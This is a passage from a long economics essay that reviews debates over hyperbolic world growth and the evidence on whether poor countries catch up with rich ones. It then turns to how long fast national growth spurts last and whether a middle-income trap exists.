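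Hanson had only two earlier transitions to learn from, or three if the growth of animal brains over 550 million years counts as a mode. That is too few to estimate a range with any confidence. His industrial mode also fits recent growth poorly. When two modes contribute equally, growth is the average of their rates, so his preferred model implies world growth of about 5.5 percent in 2020 and more after that. Actual growth has been about 3 percent a year.

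### Was growth already rising before 1700?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned the data before 1700, the weakest part of the case for hyperbolic growth. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also ran a regression like Kremer's using only population data up to 1700. The estimated exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He gave this result little weight because the data are so poor.

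Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that the Industrial Revolution was a separate event that removed a constraint on growth. He points out that most economic historians explain it this way. The historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, which made labour-saving machines profitable to invent. Farming societies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and fossil fuels removed that limit. If population size mattered most, the Industrial Revolution would more likely have happened in China than in Britain. China had perhaps 30 times as many people and comparable technology, yet it made very little technical progress in the same period.

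Roodman replied in the discussion below the essay. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, when any B above zero leads to a singularity and Roodman's own estimate is about half of Kremer's. He also objected that Garfinkel, like most writers on the subject, had no explicit model of the random errors. Without one, any curve can fit any data, because any gap between the two can be attributed to error. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms, and also objected that Kremer's model leaves out changes in institutions and culture. Roodman answered that economists count both as part of technology, and that both could improve faster in a larger population if it contains more societies trying out different arrangements.

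Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, added that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, the only period with usable data, and that a few separate exponentials fit that period badly. Garfinkel replied that nobody should expect a clean curve during a transition, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had given the Old World a one-off boost in population.

Garfinkel is right that the early data cannot show whether growth was rising before 1500, so a fit that spans ten thousand years is weaker evidence than it looks. But the dispute matters less for the future than it first appears. Roodman accepts that growth may have come in bursts, and points out that Hanson's growth modes would also end in a singularity if each kept arriving sooner and running faster. Garfinkel notes that the growth rate has jumped twice, and that someone who knew only this should put the chance of at least one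 more jump above half. This estimate does not cover when the next jump would come, and the last two were thousands of years apart.

### The demographic transition and the value of extrapolation

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to more people, and since the 1960s it mostly has not. Birth rates fall as countries grow richer, a pattern known as the demographic transition. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures. The curve had fitted well up to then, and they used it to project an infinite population in November 2026.

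Growth in world output also peaked in the 1960s, which suggests a connection. With the loop broken, there is no longer a reason to expect growth to keep rising towards infinity. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median date moved from 2047 to 2175. AI Impacts also names slower population growth as a possible reason for the gap between the old trend and the last half-century.

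Yet falling birth rates do not explain why growth in output per person slowed. World population nearly doubled between 1973 and 2019. If the rate of technological progress were proportional to population, as in Kremer's model, it should have nearly doubled too, and with slower population growth more of the gain should have gone into income per person. Instead, growth in output per person fell by about a percentage point after 1973. The end of postwar recovery accounts for some of this. The rest suggests that the link between population and new ideas is weaker than Kremer assumed, probably because ideas get harder to find.

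Higher output could again lead to more research if it directly increased the number of researchers, for example by paying for machines that do research. Past growth rates don't show whether this will happen.

Extrapolating a constant growth rate has a poor record too. Output grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Projecting that rate forward from 1700 gives output of about $720 billion in 2019, one hundredth of the actual figure. The long record is therefore a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 3 percent, and to give some probability to growth far outside the range of the past fifty years.

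Hyperbolic growth models are a bad guide to dates. AI Impacts found that the trend from 1300 to 1950 pointed to a singularity in the late twentieth century. With data up to 2000, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2031, or 2022 with De Long's figures. With data up to 2019, the median is 2047, 16 years later. The date moves because the models calculate the number of years to the singularity from today's growth rate, using the formula T = 1 / (B × g₀), where g₀ is that growth rate and B measures how strongly growth rises with output. If growth stays at 3 percent, the formula puts the singularity 61 years away, whatever the current year.

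## Cross-country tests of whether poor countries catch up

The world economy could also grow faster if poorer countries caught up with richer ones, and the evidence on this is much better than the evidence on ancient output. Since the mid-1980s economists have used national accounts to test whether poor countries grow faster per person than rich ones. Until about 1990 they did not, and on average the gap widened. Since about 2000 the average poor country has been catching up, though very slowly. Outside China and India, progress has stalled since the pandemic.

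### Why Solow's model predicts catch-up

The American economist Robert Solow published the standard model of growth in 1956. Its core is an equation for output per worker:

y = A × k^α

Here y is output per worker, k is capital per worker (machines, buildings, roads) and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is below one, so capital has diminishing returns. For example, a tailor gains a lot from a first sewing machine but almost nothing from a third. With α at one third, a common estimate for rich countries, doubling capital per worker raises output per worker by only 26 percent.

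Suppose two countries have the same technology and each saves 18 percent of its income, but the poorer one has an eighth as much capital per worker. Its output per worker is then half as high, so each unit of its capital produces four times as much. The rich country's capital is worth three years of output, so its saving adds 6 percent to the stock each year, which we assume is just enough to replace worn-out machines, equip new workers and keep up with technology. The poor country's capital is worth only nine months of output, so the same saving rate adds 24 percent. The extra 18 points make its output per worker grow six points a year faster than the rich country's, and this advantage shrinks as capital builds up.

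Each country approaches a long-run path that economists call its steady state. Close to that path, the model gives the convergence rate as:

β = (1 − α) × (n + x + d)

where n is population growth, x is the growth of technology and d is the rate at which capital wears out. If the three add up to 6 percent and α is one third, β is 4 percent a year, and a country closes half of its remaining gap in 17 years.

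In Solow's model, two countries end up equally rich only if they share a steady state. A country that saves half as much as an otherwise identical one ends up about 30 percent poorer. The model therefore predicts conditional convergence in general, and unconditional convergence only if countries have similar saving rates, population growth and technology. Poor countries can also grow faster by copying methods from the technological frontier.

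### Growth rates and dispersion

Economists test the prediction by regressing each country's growth on its income at the start:

(1/T) × ln(y_end / y_start) = a − b × ln(y_start) + ε

The left side is average growth in GDP per person over T years, and ε stands for everything else that affected growth. If b is positive, poorer countries grew faster. The convergence rate β follows from b = (1 − e^(−βT)) / T, and the half-life of the gap is ln 2 / β, or about 35 years if β is 2 percent a year. To test conditional convergence, economists add measures of saving, schooling or institutions to the right side.

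Faster growth in poor countries, which economists call β-convergence, does not guarantee that incomes become more equal. The narrowing of the spread itself, usually the standard deviation of log income across countries, is σ-convergence. Wars, commodity booms and debt crises keep pushing countries apart while catch-up pulls them together. If countries close a share c of the gap in a given period:

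new variance = (1 − c)² × old variance + variance of shocks

The sons of very tall fathers are on average shorter than their fathers, yet men's heights do not become more equal from one generation to the next. Milton Friedman complained in 1992 that growth economists were falling for the old regression fallacy when they took a negative relationship between initial income and growth as proof that incomes were converging.

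### Testing the prediction, 1986 to 2013

William Baumol started the debate in 1986 with Maddison's figures for 16 industrial countries. The poorer a country was in 1870, the faster it grew up to 1979. The relationship was so strong that a country's income in 1870 was almost unrelated to its income a century later.

Two years later Brad De Long replied that the choice of countries had produced the result. Maddison had compiled long series mostly for countries rich by the 1970s, so a country that was poor in 1870 could get into the sample only by growing fast, as Japan had. De Long instead picked countries that had looked promising in 1870, which added Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, among others, and removed Japan. About half of the convergence disappeared. Plausible errors in the 1870 figures accounted for most of the rest. If historians underestimate a country's early income,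 the country appears to have started poorer and grown faster than it did.

Larger samples did not support unconditional convergence either. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist, studied about a hundred countries between 1960 and 1985 and found no tendency for the poor ones to grow faster. Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reported in 1992 that American states had converged at about 2 percent a year, but countries had not converged. When they held school enrolment and government consumption constant, they found that countries also converged at about 2 percent a year.

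Solow's model with α at one third implies a convergence rate of 4 percent a year, about twice the estimated rate. In 1992 Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil offered an explanation that treated education and skills as a second kind of capital with its own share of income. If physical and human capital each have a share of one third, returns diminish more slowly, because a country can add schools as well as machines. The convergence rate falls to (1 − 2/3) × 6 = 2 percent, close to the estimates. With data on schooling added, their version of the model accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in income between countries.

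The estimate of about 2 percent has held up well in studies of this kind. Barro (2014), in *Convergence and Modernization*, estimated a conditional convergence rate of 1.7 percent a year for a panel of countries since 1960. But a conditional rate measures how fast a country approaches its own steady state, which may be a tenth of American income.

Over the long run, the income gap between rich and poor countries had widened enormously. Almost no poor country has income figures for 1870, so in "Divergence, Big Time" (1997) Lant Pritchett reasoned from the lowest income on which a population can survive, about $250 per person a year in 1985 prices. The poorest countries had about $400 in 1990. If they had grown by 1.8 percent a year since 1870, roughly the American rate, their income in 1870 would have been less than $50. They must therefore have grown much more slowly than the United States.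 Pritchett calculated that the ratio of income in the richest country to income in the poorest rose from about 9 in 1870 to about 45 in 1990.

Output per worker did converge in formal manufacturing. Dani Rodrik, another Harvard economist, compared its industries across 118 countries in a 2013 paper. He found that output per worker grew faster in industries that started further behind, closing 2.9 percent of the gap each year, even when he did not control for other differences between countries. This may be because factories sell into world markets and can buy the same machines everywhere. But formal manufacturing employs few people in the poorest countries, and its share of employment grew slowly there, so its catch-up did little to raise national averages.

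### The sign changes around 2000

As late as 2020, a survey by Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou described a broad consensus that poor countries were not catching up unconditionally. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, argued that this view had been out of date for decades. They ran Barro and Sala-i-Martin's regression for starting years from 1960 to 2010, with each period ending in 2018 or 2019. They used the Penn World Table (a database of national accounts adjusted for PPP), World Bank data and the Maddison Project, and left out oil producers and countries with fewer than a million people.

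For starting years up to 1995, the estimates showed either divergence or nothing statistically significant. For later starting years, all three sources showed convergence. For 2000 to 2019, with 124 countries, the convergence rate was 0.425 percent a year, which gives the gap a half-life of ln 2 / 0.00425, or 163 years. Patel and colleagues use a slightly different formula and get 170. The standard error of the rate is 0.156 percentage points, so the 95 percent range for the half-life runs from about 95 years to nearly 600.

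At this rate, a country with a quarter of frontier income grows only 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the frontier, compared with 2.8 points at the classic 2 percent convergence rate.

Their data by income group show where the change came from. Low-income countries here are those with GDP per person below about 8 percent of the American level, and high-income countries are those above about a third. The figures are average annual growth in GDP per person, in percent.

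| Decade from | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income | Share of low-income countries that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 24 percent |
| 1970 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 24 percent |
| 1980 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 42 percent |
| 1990 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37 percent |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 16 percent |
| 2010 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 16 percent |

Growth rose by more in poor countries than it fell in rich ones, and far fewer poor countries had a disastrous decade. Middle-income countries did best in the 2000s. Over the period of convergence, they grew between half and three quarters of a percentage point faster than their income alone would predict. Development economists had worried that such countries would fall into a "middle-income trap", becoming too expensive to compete with poor countries before they could innovate like rich ones.

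Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, reached a similar result by a different method. They measured growth over ten-year windows, moving the starting year forward from 1960. Poor and rich countries diverged at 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. Johnson and Papageorgiou had found no convergence in similar data partly because they always measured from 1960, which mixes the earlier divergence with the later convergence.

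### Why the sign changed

Kremer and his co-authors looked for the cause in the factors that economists use to predict growth. The gap between conditional and unconditional convergence depends on two things:

conditional rate − unconditional rate = (how much more of the factor richer countries have) × (how much extra growth the factor brings)

In the 1980s richer countries had better schools and institutions, and countries with these advantages grew faster. This hid poor countries' underlying tendency to catch up. By the 2000s most policies and institutions were less strongly linked to growth. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on Freedom House's political rights ratings in 1985 could expect to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. For 2005 to 2015 the score predicted almost no difference in growth. The rate of catch-up among countries with similar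 policies and institutions (conditional convergence) showed no clear trend, while the rate across all countries (unconditional convergence) rose to match it.

Poor countries had also changed. Of 20 measures that the economists could compare over time, such as schooling and inflation, 17 had become more alike across countries between 1985 and 2015. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that poor countries caught up because they adopted better policies. Perhaps only terrible institutions hold growth back, and fewer countries now have them. Alternatively, the growth regressions of the 1990s may have fitted chance patterns of their own period and so failed on new data.

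Slower growth in rich countries also contributed to convergence. A replication of the paper, also titled *Converging to Convergence*, gives average growth per person for each quarter of countries by income. The richest quarter grew by 1.3 percent a year in the decade from 2000 and 0.3 percent in the decade from 2007, which includes the financial crisis. The poorest quarter grew by 3.3 percent and then 3.0 percent. The convergence coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.76 between those decades, even though all four groups slowed down.

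The spread of incomes has narrowed only a little since 2000. In the replication, the standard deviation of log income rises from 0.95 in 1960 to 1.22 in 2000, then falls to 1.17 by 2010 and is still there in 2017. Countries closed about 6.5 percent of the gap in the decade from 2000, which on its own would have cut the standard deviation from 1.22 to 1.14. But ten-year growth typically varies between countries by a standard deviation of about 0.28 log points, and adding that variation using the variance formula brings the total back up to 1.17. Without any convergence, it would have risen to 1.25.

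### The dispute over country fixed effects

The sharpest criticism came from Acemoglu and Molina (2022), who argued in *Comment* that Kremer and his co-authors had left out country fixed effects. These are separate constants for each country that capture everything permanent about it, such as its geography or legal tradition. Without them, the regression assumes that Niger and Switzerland are heading for the same income. If each is instead close to its own steady state, both grow at similar rates, and the regression estimates a convergence rate near zero.

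Acemoglu and Molina estimated a separate convergence rate for each country and found convergence in 88 percent of them, while the single regression without fixed effects showed none. With fixed effects, countries converged in every decade, at rates about 50 times the estimates without them and with no trend over time. The apparent change around 2000 came entirely from a bias whose size varied over time.

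Kremer and his co-authors accept that the estimates change in this way, and they also find a rate of at least 10 percent a year when they include fixed effects. But they object that fixed effects absorb the lasting differences between countries, which are what a study of catch-up is about. When they allowed each country's constant to change from decade to decade, the constants moved closer together after 1990. They also argue that annual data, which Acemoglu and Molina prefer, make convergence look too fast. If statisticians understate a country's GDP one year and correct it the next, the country appears to recover quickly.

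Kremer and his co-authors are more convincing on the size of the income gap, because a country that returns quickly to its own low income path stays poor. The criticism is stronger against their claim that institutions now matter less for growth. Acemoglu and Molina estimate that a lasting move to democracy raises GDP per person by about 20 percent after 25 years, and they find no sign that this effect has weakened.

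Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, think that both sides use the wrong method. Ordinary fixed effects still assume that every country would grow at the same rate in the long run. Pesaran and Smith let countries differ in how much they gain from new world technology. They applied each method to data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, and their estimate of the convergence rate rose each time they relaxed the assumptions. When they repeated the work on democracy, its estimated effect became smaller and statistically insignificant.

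The table sets these rates beside the earlier ones, with half-lives calculated as ln 2 / β.

| Estimate | What countries converge on | Rate (percent a year) | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barro and Sala-i-Martin, US states | a common income | 2 | 35 |
| Rodrik, manufacturing | a common productivity level | 2.9 | 24 |
| Barro, since 1960 | an income set by schooling, policies and so on | 1.7 | 41 |
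| Patel and colleagues, 2000–2019 | a common income | 0.4 | 163 |
| Kremer and colleagues, decade from 2007 | a common income | 0.8 | about 90 |
| Pesaran and Smith, no fixed effects | a common income | 0.3–0.6 | 115–230 |
| Pesaran and Smith, fixed effects | each country's own level, with the same growth rate | 3 | 23 |
| Pesaran and Smith, differing trends | each country's own path | 11 | 6 |

The 11 percent in the last row mostly reflects recovery from recessions, because its lag of about six years matches the length of a business cycle. Pesaran and Smith conclude that convergence between countries is very slow and reject Kremer's claim of a new era. An average over seventy years cannot rule out a change around 2000, but their objection to the method applies to any period.

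Researchers disagree mostly about what caused the trend and whether it will last. Every cross-country estimate without control variables puts recent economy-wide catch-up below 1 percent of the gap a year.

### Counting countries or counting people

All the regressions above count each country once, so The Gambia has as much influence as India. That suits a test of Solow's model, in which every country is one experiment, but we can learn little from it about the typical person in a poor country, because China and India together have more than a third of the world's people.

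According to Patel and colleagues, American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. From 1990 to 2017 India closed about 1.6 percent of the logarithmic gap each year, four times the rate for the average country. China's income per person rose from 29.2 to 33.5 percent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, according to an article on interest.co.nz. This means China closed about 2.4 percent of the logarithmic gap each year.

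Paul and Sumner, two development economists, used World Bank data on average incomes to measure inequality between countries, both counting each country once and weighting countries by population. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is zero if every country has the same average income and approaches one if a single country has all the income. The unweighted coefficient fell from 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015, and the weighted one fell much further, from 0.68 to 0.44. Without China and India, the weighted coefficient rose from 0.55 in 1990 to 0.62 in 2024.

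The rise in the coefficient when China and India are excluded overstates how badly the other countries have done. Population grows fastest in the poorest countries, and as their weight increases, the coefficient can rise even if no country falls further behind. Still, most of the narrowing of income gaps between the world's people since 1990 came from China and India.

The unweighted result does not depend on China and India, because they are only two of more than a hundred observations, but it does depend on which regions are included. The convergence rate rose by about 0.75 points a year when Patel and colleagues left out sub-Saharan Africa, and fell significantly when they left out Asia. Africa lowers the average mainly because it has many of the countries furthest behind, and they have grown slowly.

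*Growing Pains?*, another comment on Kremer's paper, points out that inequality within countries rose while poor countries were catching up, so this was less good for the world's poorest people than national averages suggest.

### Convergence since 2015

Catch-up had slowed before the pandemic. In the table by decade, low-income countries grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than high-income ones in the 2000s and 0.65 points faster in the 2010s. Paul and Sumner find that inequality between countries stopped falling around 2015, whether or not they weight by population.

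Nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with the richest economies since 2019, according to the World Bank. The Bank expects a quarter of all developing economies to be poorer at the end of 2026 than they were in 2019. That share is a third among low-income economies and half among economies that are fragile or in conflict. High-income economies should be back on their pre-pandemic path of GDP per person by 2027, while developing economies will still be about 6 percent below theirs, according to BusinessDay's report on the same forecasts.

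The World Bank's *The global economy in five charts* (2026) projects that by 2028, almost a decade after the pandemic began, developing economies other than China and India will as a group have gained no ground on advanced economies. The Bank adds up output at market exchange rates, so large economies such as Brazil, Mexico, Russia and Turkey dominate the total, and the average country may have done somewhat better or worse.

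The World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026) forecasts total growth of 5.4 percent in 2026 and 5.6 percent in 2027 in low-income countries, compared with 1.5 and 1.9 percent in high-income countries. The gap is probably smaller per person, because the population of low-income countries grew by about 2.6 percent a year in 2008–17, on the IMF's figures, while that of advanced economies now grows by about 0.3 percent. If those rates still hold, output per person in low-income countries fell by about 2.5 percent relative to high-income countries between 2023 and 2025, largely because total output in low-income countries rose by only 1.2 percent in 2023. It would rise by about 4 percent relative to high-income countries from 2026 to 2028.

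That would be about 1.4 points a year. For a country with a twentieth of advanced-economy income, it would close about 0.5 percent of the gap each year, roughly the slow pace that Patel and his co-authors found for 2000 to 2019. In January the World Bank (2026) forecast similar growth for low-income countries and judged that it would not narrow the gap between developing and advanced economies. The gap in dollars will widen, because a person with $1,000 a year gains $28 from 2.8 percent growth, while a person with $50,000 gains $650 from 1.3 percent.

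Sub-Saharan Africa, home to most low-income countries, has been slipping behind for much longer. Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros find in *Are the Poorest Catching Up?* that its income per person has grown by 0.8 percent a year since 1990, half the world rate. They accept that regressions show convergence on average, but many of the poorest countries keep falling further behind. The average can hide this because faster growth in other developing countries outweighs their slow growth.

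*Growth, Interrupted*, an IMF working paper by Imam and Temple (2025), finds that conflicts and debt crises help explain why relatively poor countries stay that way. It estimates how likely countries are to move up or down between income groups, and lets those odds change when a country enters a major crisis. Few people will invest in a country at war or in default, so having little capital is not enough to make it grow quickly.

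Peaceful countries face a milder version of the same problem. Government debt in developing economies is at a record high, and private investment has grown less than half as fast in the 2020s as in the 2010s, according to the World Bank. In Solow's model, catch-up depends on that investment.

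## How long fast growth lasts in single countries

The average poor country closes less than 1 percent of the income gap a year, but a few countries have closed it many times faster. The best-known list of them is in the *Growth Report* (2008) of the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of policymakers and economists led by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence. The list has 13 economies that had grown by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer since 1950: Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. At 7 percent, output doubles about every ten years and is 5.4 times as large after 25.

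The 7 percent is growth in total output. In Botswana and Oman, population grew by around 3 percent a year, so output per person grew much more slowly.

The Commission thought the 13 had five things in common. They sold to the world market and brought in foreign technology, kept inflation and public debt under control, and saved and invested heavily, usually at least a quarter of GDP. They let markets decide where most capital and labour went, and their governments were capable and put growth first. But the list includes only countries that grew fast, so it leaves out any that did all five things and still grew slowly.

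Only six of the 13 economies kept growing until they were rich: Hong Kong, Japan, Malta, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Brazil is the clearest failure. Its output per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then not at all for 22 years (Pritchett and Summers, 2013, *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*).

### Japan, South Korea and China

The table gives growth in output per person, in percent a year. The dates of the fast spells come from Pritchett and Summers, whose statistical procedure splits each country's record at the years when its growth changed most. China's later growth rate is calculated from official figures. The last column uses Maddison's data for Japan and South Korea and Pritchett and Summers's figure for China.

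| Country | Fast spell | Growth during it | Growth afterwards | Income at the end, relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0 | 3.4 | about 65 percent |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.9 | 4.4 | about 40 percent |
| China | 1977–2010 | 8.2 | 5.6 (2013–2023) | about 17 percent |

Japan's growth had several sources of similar size. Edward Denison and William Chung estimated in 1976 that output grew by 8.8 percent a year between 1953 and 1971. Capital contributed 2.1 points, more and better-trained labour 1.9, new knowledge 2.0 and economies of scale 1.9. About one point came from people leaving farms and small family businesses for more productive work. Farming employed nearly half of Japanese workers in 1950 and less than a fifth in 1970, so fewer people were left to move when growth slowed. Exports were only about a tenth of GDP, but they paid for the oil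 and machinery that Japan had to import.

South Korea relied more on adding inputs. Alwyn Young calculated in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) that its output outside farming grew by 10.3 percent a year from 1966 to 1990. Labour, including better schooling, contributed about 4.5 points, capital about 4.1, and total factor productivity (TFP), the part that measured labour and capital do not explain, only 1.7. Young argued that a country can make such gains only once. The share of women in paid work can rise, and investment can grow from a small share of GDP to more than a third, but neither share can rise indefinitely. Exports rose from about 3 percent of GDP in 1960 to roughly a third in the late 1980s, and selling abroad forced Korean firms to meet foreign standards. After the fast spell ended, growth averaged 4.4 percent a year for about two decades, despite the crisis of 1997.

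China's TFP grew faster than South Korea's. Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins estimated that China's output grew by 9.3 percent a year between 1978 and 2004, with 3.6 points from TFP, 3.2 from capital per worker and most of the rest from a growing workforce. Part of the TFP gain came from workers leaving farms, which employed 71 percent of workers in 1978 and 37 percent in 2010. Another part came from the end of central planning, because farmers and firms that could keep their profits made better use of the same land and machines. Exports reached more than a third of GDP in 2006.

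China slowed at a much lower income than Japan or South Korea did. Later price surveys put China's 2011 income closer to a fifth of the American level than to 17 percent, but that is still half the level at which South Korea slowed. China's total growth fell from about 10 percent a year over three decades to 5 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects 4.5 percent in 2026 and 4 percent in 2027, according to SteelOrbis (2026).

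The income gap cannot explain China's slowdown. China now has about a third of American income per person. Japan was at that point in 1960, and its output per person then grew by 9 percent a year for a decade. But China's working-age population began to shrink in the early 2010s, while Japan's was still growing in 1960. China was also already investing more than 45 percent of GDP, a larger share than Japan in 1960. Much of that investment went into housing, where building has slumped since 2021, and more of it would add little to growth.

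India is still growing fast. *Is innovation the only way out of the middle-income trap?* (Patgiri, 2026) reports that its output in April to June 2026 was 7.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and SteelOrbis reports an IMF forecast of 7.4 percent for the calendar year. The IMF attributes India's growth to domestic demand and services, whereas the East Asian economies relied on manufacturing exports. Software and business services employ few people, and close to half of Indian workers still farm. India could still gain a lot of growth by moving farm workers into other industries, as Japan and South Korea already have, but only if those industries hire them. India isn't yet a candidate for the Commission's list, because its growth since 2003 has averaged only about 6.5 percent.

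### How often growth spurts start and how long they last

Japan, South Korea and China are unusual cases. To find out what usually happens, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched 106 countries for every growth spurt between 1957 and 1992. A spurt had to raise growth in output per person by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5 percent, and last eight years. Output also had to end up above its earlier peak, which rules out recoveries from a slump.

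They found 83 spurts, far more than they expected, in 60 of the countries. A typical country had a 2.8 percent chance of starting one in any year, or about one in four over a decade. The average spurt raised growth by 4.7 percentage points. The chance was 4.9 percent a year in Asia and 1.9 percent in Africa, although Africa had the most spurts because it has so many countries. The count depends on the eight-year rule. A five-year rule gives 125 spurts and a ten-year rule gives 37.

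Spurts were easier to start than to sustain. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of them for another ten years. Growth stayed above 2 percent in 37, fell to between zero and 2 percent in 16, and turned negative in the other 16. Spurts that followed economic reform were more likely to last than those that began with an outside shock, such as a rise in the price of a country's exports. But most reforms produced no spurt, and most spurts followed no reform or political change. A government could therefore adopt all five of the Commission's features and still wait a long time for results.

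Very fast growth is rarer. Werker (2012) looked for countries whose total output had grown by 10 percent a year over at least eight years and found 33 episodes in half a century. No country had more than one. The longest, China's, lasted 33 years. Some episodes were only recoveries, such as Liberia's after its output collapsed in a civil war.

Pritchett and Summers make the strongest statistical case that fast growth fades. They found 28 episodes since 1950 of output per person growing by more than 6 percent a year, with a median length of nine years. Seven episodes were still under way when the data ended around 2010. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 ended in a slowdown, and the other two (South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991) led into even faster growth. Median growth after the episodes ended was 2.1 percent, almost exactly the world average.

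The nine-year figure slightly understates how long fast growth lasts, because the procedure counts South Korea's 29 fast years and China's 33 as two episodes each, though it counts Taiwan's 32 years at 6.8 percent as one. The procedure also doesn't allow episodes shorter than eight years, so it cannot show how many ended sooner.

Their broader finding doesn't depend on how they date episodes. They measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next, using a simple regression:

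growth next decade = a + ρ × growth this decade

The persistence of growth from one decade to the next, ρ, would be one if growth rates were permanent traits of countries and zero if they were pure luck. Estimates for neighbouring decades since 1950 lie between 0.2 and 0.4, averaging about 0.3, and past growth explains only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in later growth. Two decades further on, the link almost disappears. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the world average is 2 percent and ρ is 0.3, a country that grew by 9.7 percent a year, as China did in the 2000s, would be expected to grow by 2 + 0.3 × 7.7 = 4.3 percent a year in the next decade.

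In 2013, Pritchett and Summers used this approach, with an allowance for convergence, to forecast growth per person of 5.0 percent a year in China and 4.2 percent in India from 2013 to 2023. Official figures imply that actual growth was about 5.6 and 5 percent. An OECD forecast that they criticised was for 6.6 and 6.7 percent from 2011 to 2030. The simple rule gave forecasts that were a little too low, but closer than the OECD's detailed forecast in both countries.

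They were less accurate about how the slowdown would happen. They expected declines to be sudden and large more often than gradual, and thought China especially exposed because its investors depend on officials' favour instead of enforceable law. Apart from the pandemic, China's growth rate has so far fallen by a fraction of a percentage point in most years. There is also some evidence that growth has become steadier in general. Patel and colleagues find that since the 1980s, a year of good growth has been more likely to be followed by another in middle-income countries than in rich or poor ones.

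### The middle-income trap

World Bank economists Indermit Gill and Homi Kharas coined the phrase "middle-income trap" in 2007 to describe the fear that countries such as Brazil and Malaysia would get stuck between cheaper rivals and more innovative ones. If the trap exists, countries should be more likely to slow down at middle incomes than at lower or higher ones.

Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin studied cases in which growth per person had been above 3.5 percent a year and then fell by at least 2 percentage points. They found that these slowdowns clustered at incomes per person of about $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000 at PPP, and were less common in countries with more secondary schooling and more high-technology exports.

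Countries that slow down were growing fast beforehand, and fast growth tends to fade at any income. Pritchett and Summers separated the effect of income from the effect of fast growth by estimating how likely a slowdown is at each combination of the two. For a country with average growth, the chance rises from 4.5 percent at China's 2011 income to 5.7 percent at $20,000, the riskiest level. For a country growing as fast as China was, the chance is 14.4 percent at China's 2011 income. Growing fast therefore adds about ten percentage points to the risk, compared with about one for reaching the riskiest income.

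The unusually fast growth of middle-income countries in recent decades, which Patel and his co-authors call "more trampoline than trap", supports the same conclusion. Income did not fall over the 2000s in any of the middle-income countries in their sample.

The World Bank still puts the middle-income trap at the centre of its advice. *The Middle-Income Trap* (2024) counts 108 middle-income countries with 6 billion people. Only 34 economies, with fewer than 250 million people in total, have moved from middle to high income since the 1990s. More than a third of these economies had either joined the European Union or found oil. According to a Bank press release, *Middle Income Trap Hinders Progress in 108 Developing Countries* (2024), countries usually hit the trap at about a tenth of American GDP per person, now around $8,000.

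The Bank recommends that poor countries concentrate on investment, that lower-middle-income countries add technology from abroad, and that upper-middle-income countries add innovation of their own. This advice fits the growth accounts of South Korea and China, where adding capital worked well until returns fell, and it would be reasonable even if there were no trap.

The Bank's figures are weaker evidence of a trap. The Bank points out that the median income of middle-income countries has not exceeded a tenth of the American level since 1970. But countries that do well leave the group at the top and poorer ones enter at the bottom, so the median can stay flat while every member is catching up. The count of 34 is also a poor measure of catching up, because the Bank raises its income thresholds only in line with inflation, so a country could cross them by growing slowly for long enough.

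In the World Bank's latest classification, five countries, including Viet Nam and the Philippines, rose to upper-middle income and none fell, according to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026). But the Bank still warns of the middle-income trap. In October 2026 it advised Thailand, one of the Commission's 13, to use artificial intelligence to raise productivity and escape the trap, according to bangkokbiznews' *'ธนาคารโลก' แนะไทยดึง AI เพิ่มผลิตภาพ ก้าวข้ามกับดัก ‘รายได้ปานกลาง’* (2026).

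According to Denar's *СВЕТСКА БАНКА*, a World Bank report finds that North Macedonia has been on a plateau for 17 years, with total factor productivity falling and two thirds of investment going into construction. Its income still rose by 4 percentage points in a decade, to 42 percent of the European Union average, while Albania, Serbia and Montenegro gained 7 to 10 points. North Macedonia's slow catch-up is a problem, but nothing in these figures suggests that its income level is the cause.

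### Growth borrowed from the frontier

Several countries have grown by more than five percent a year for three decades. This does not show that the world can, because each was catching up with richer countries that grew slowly.

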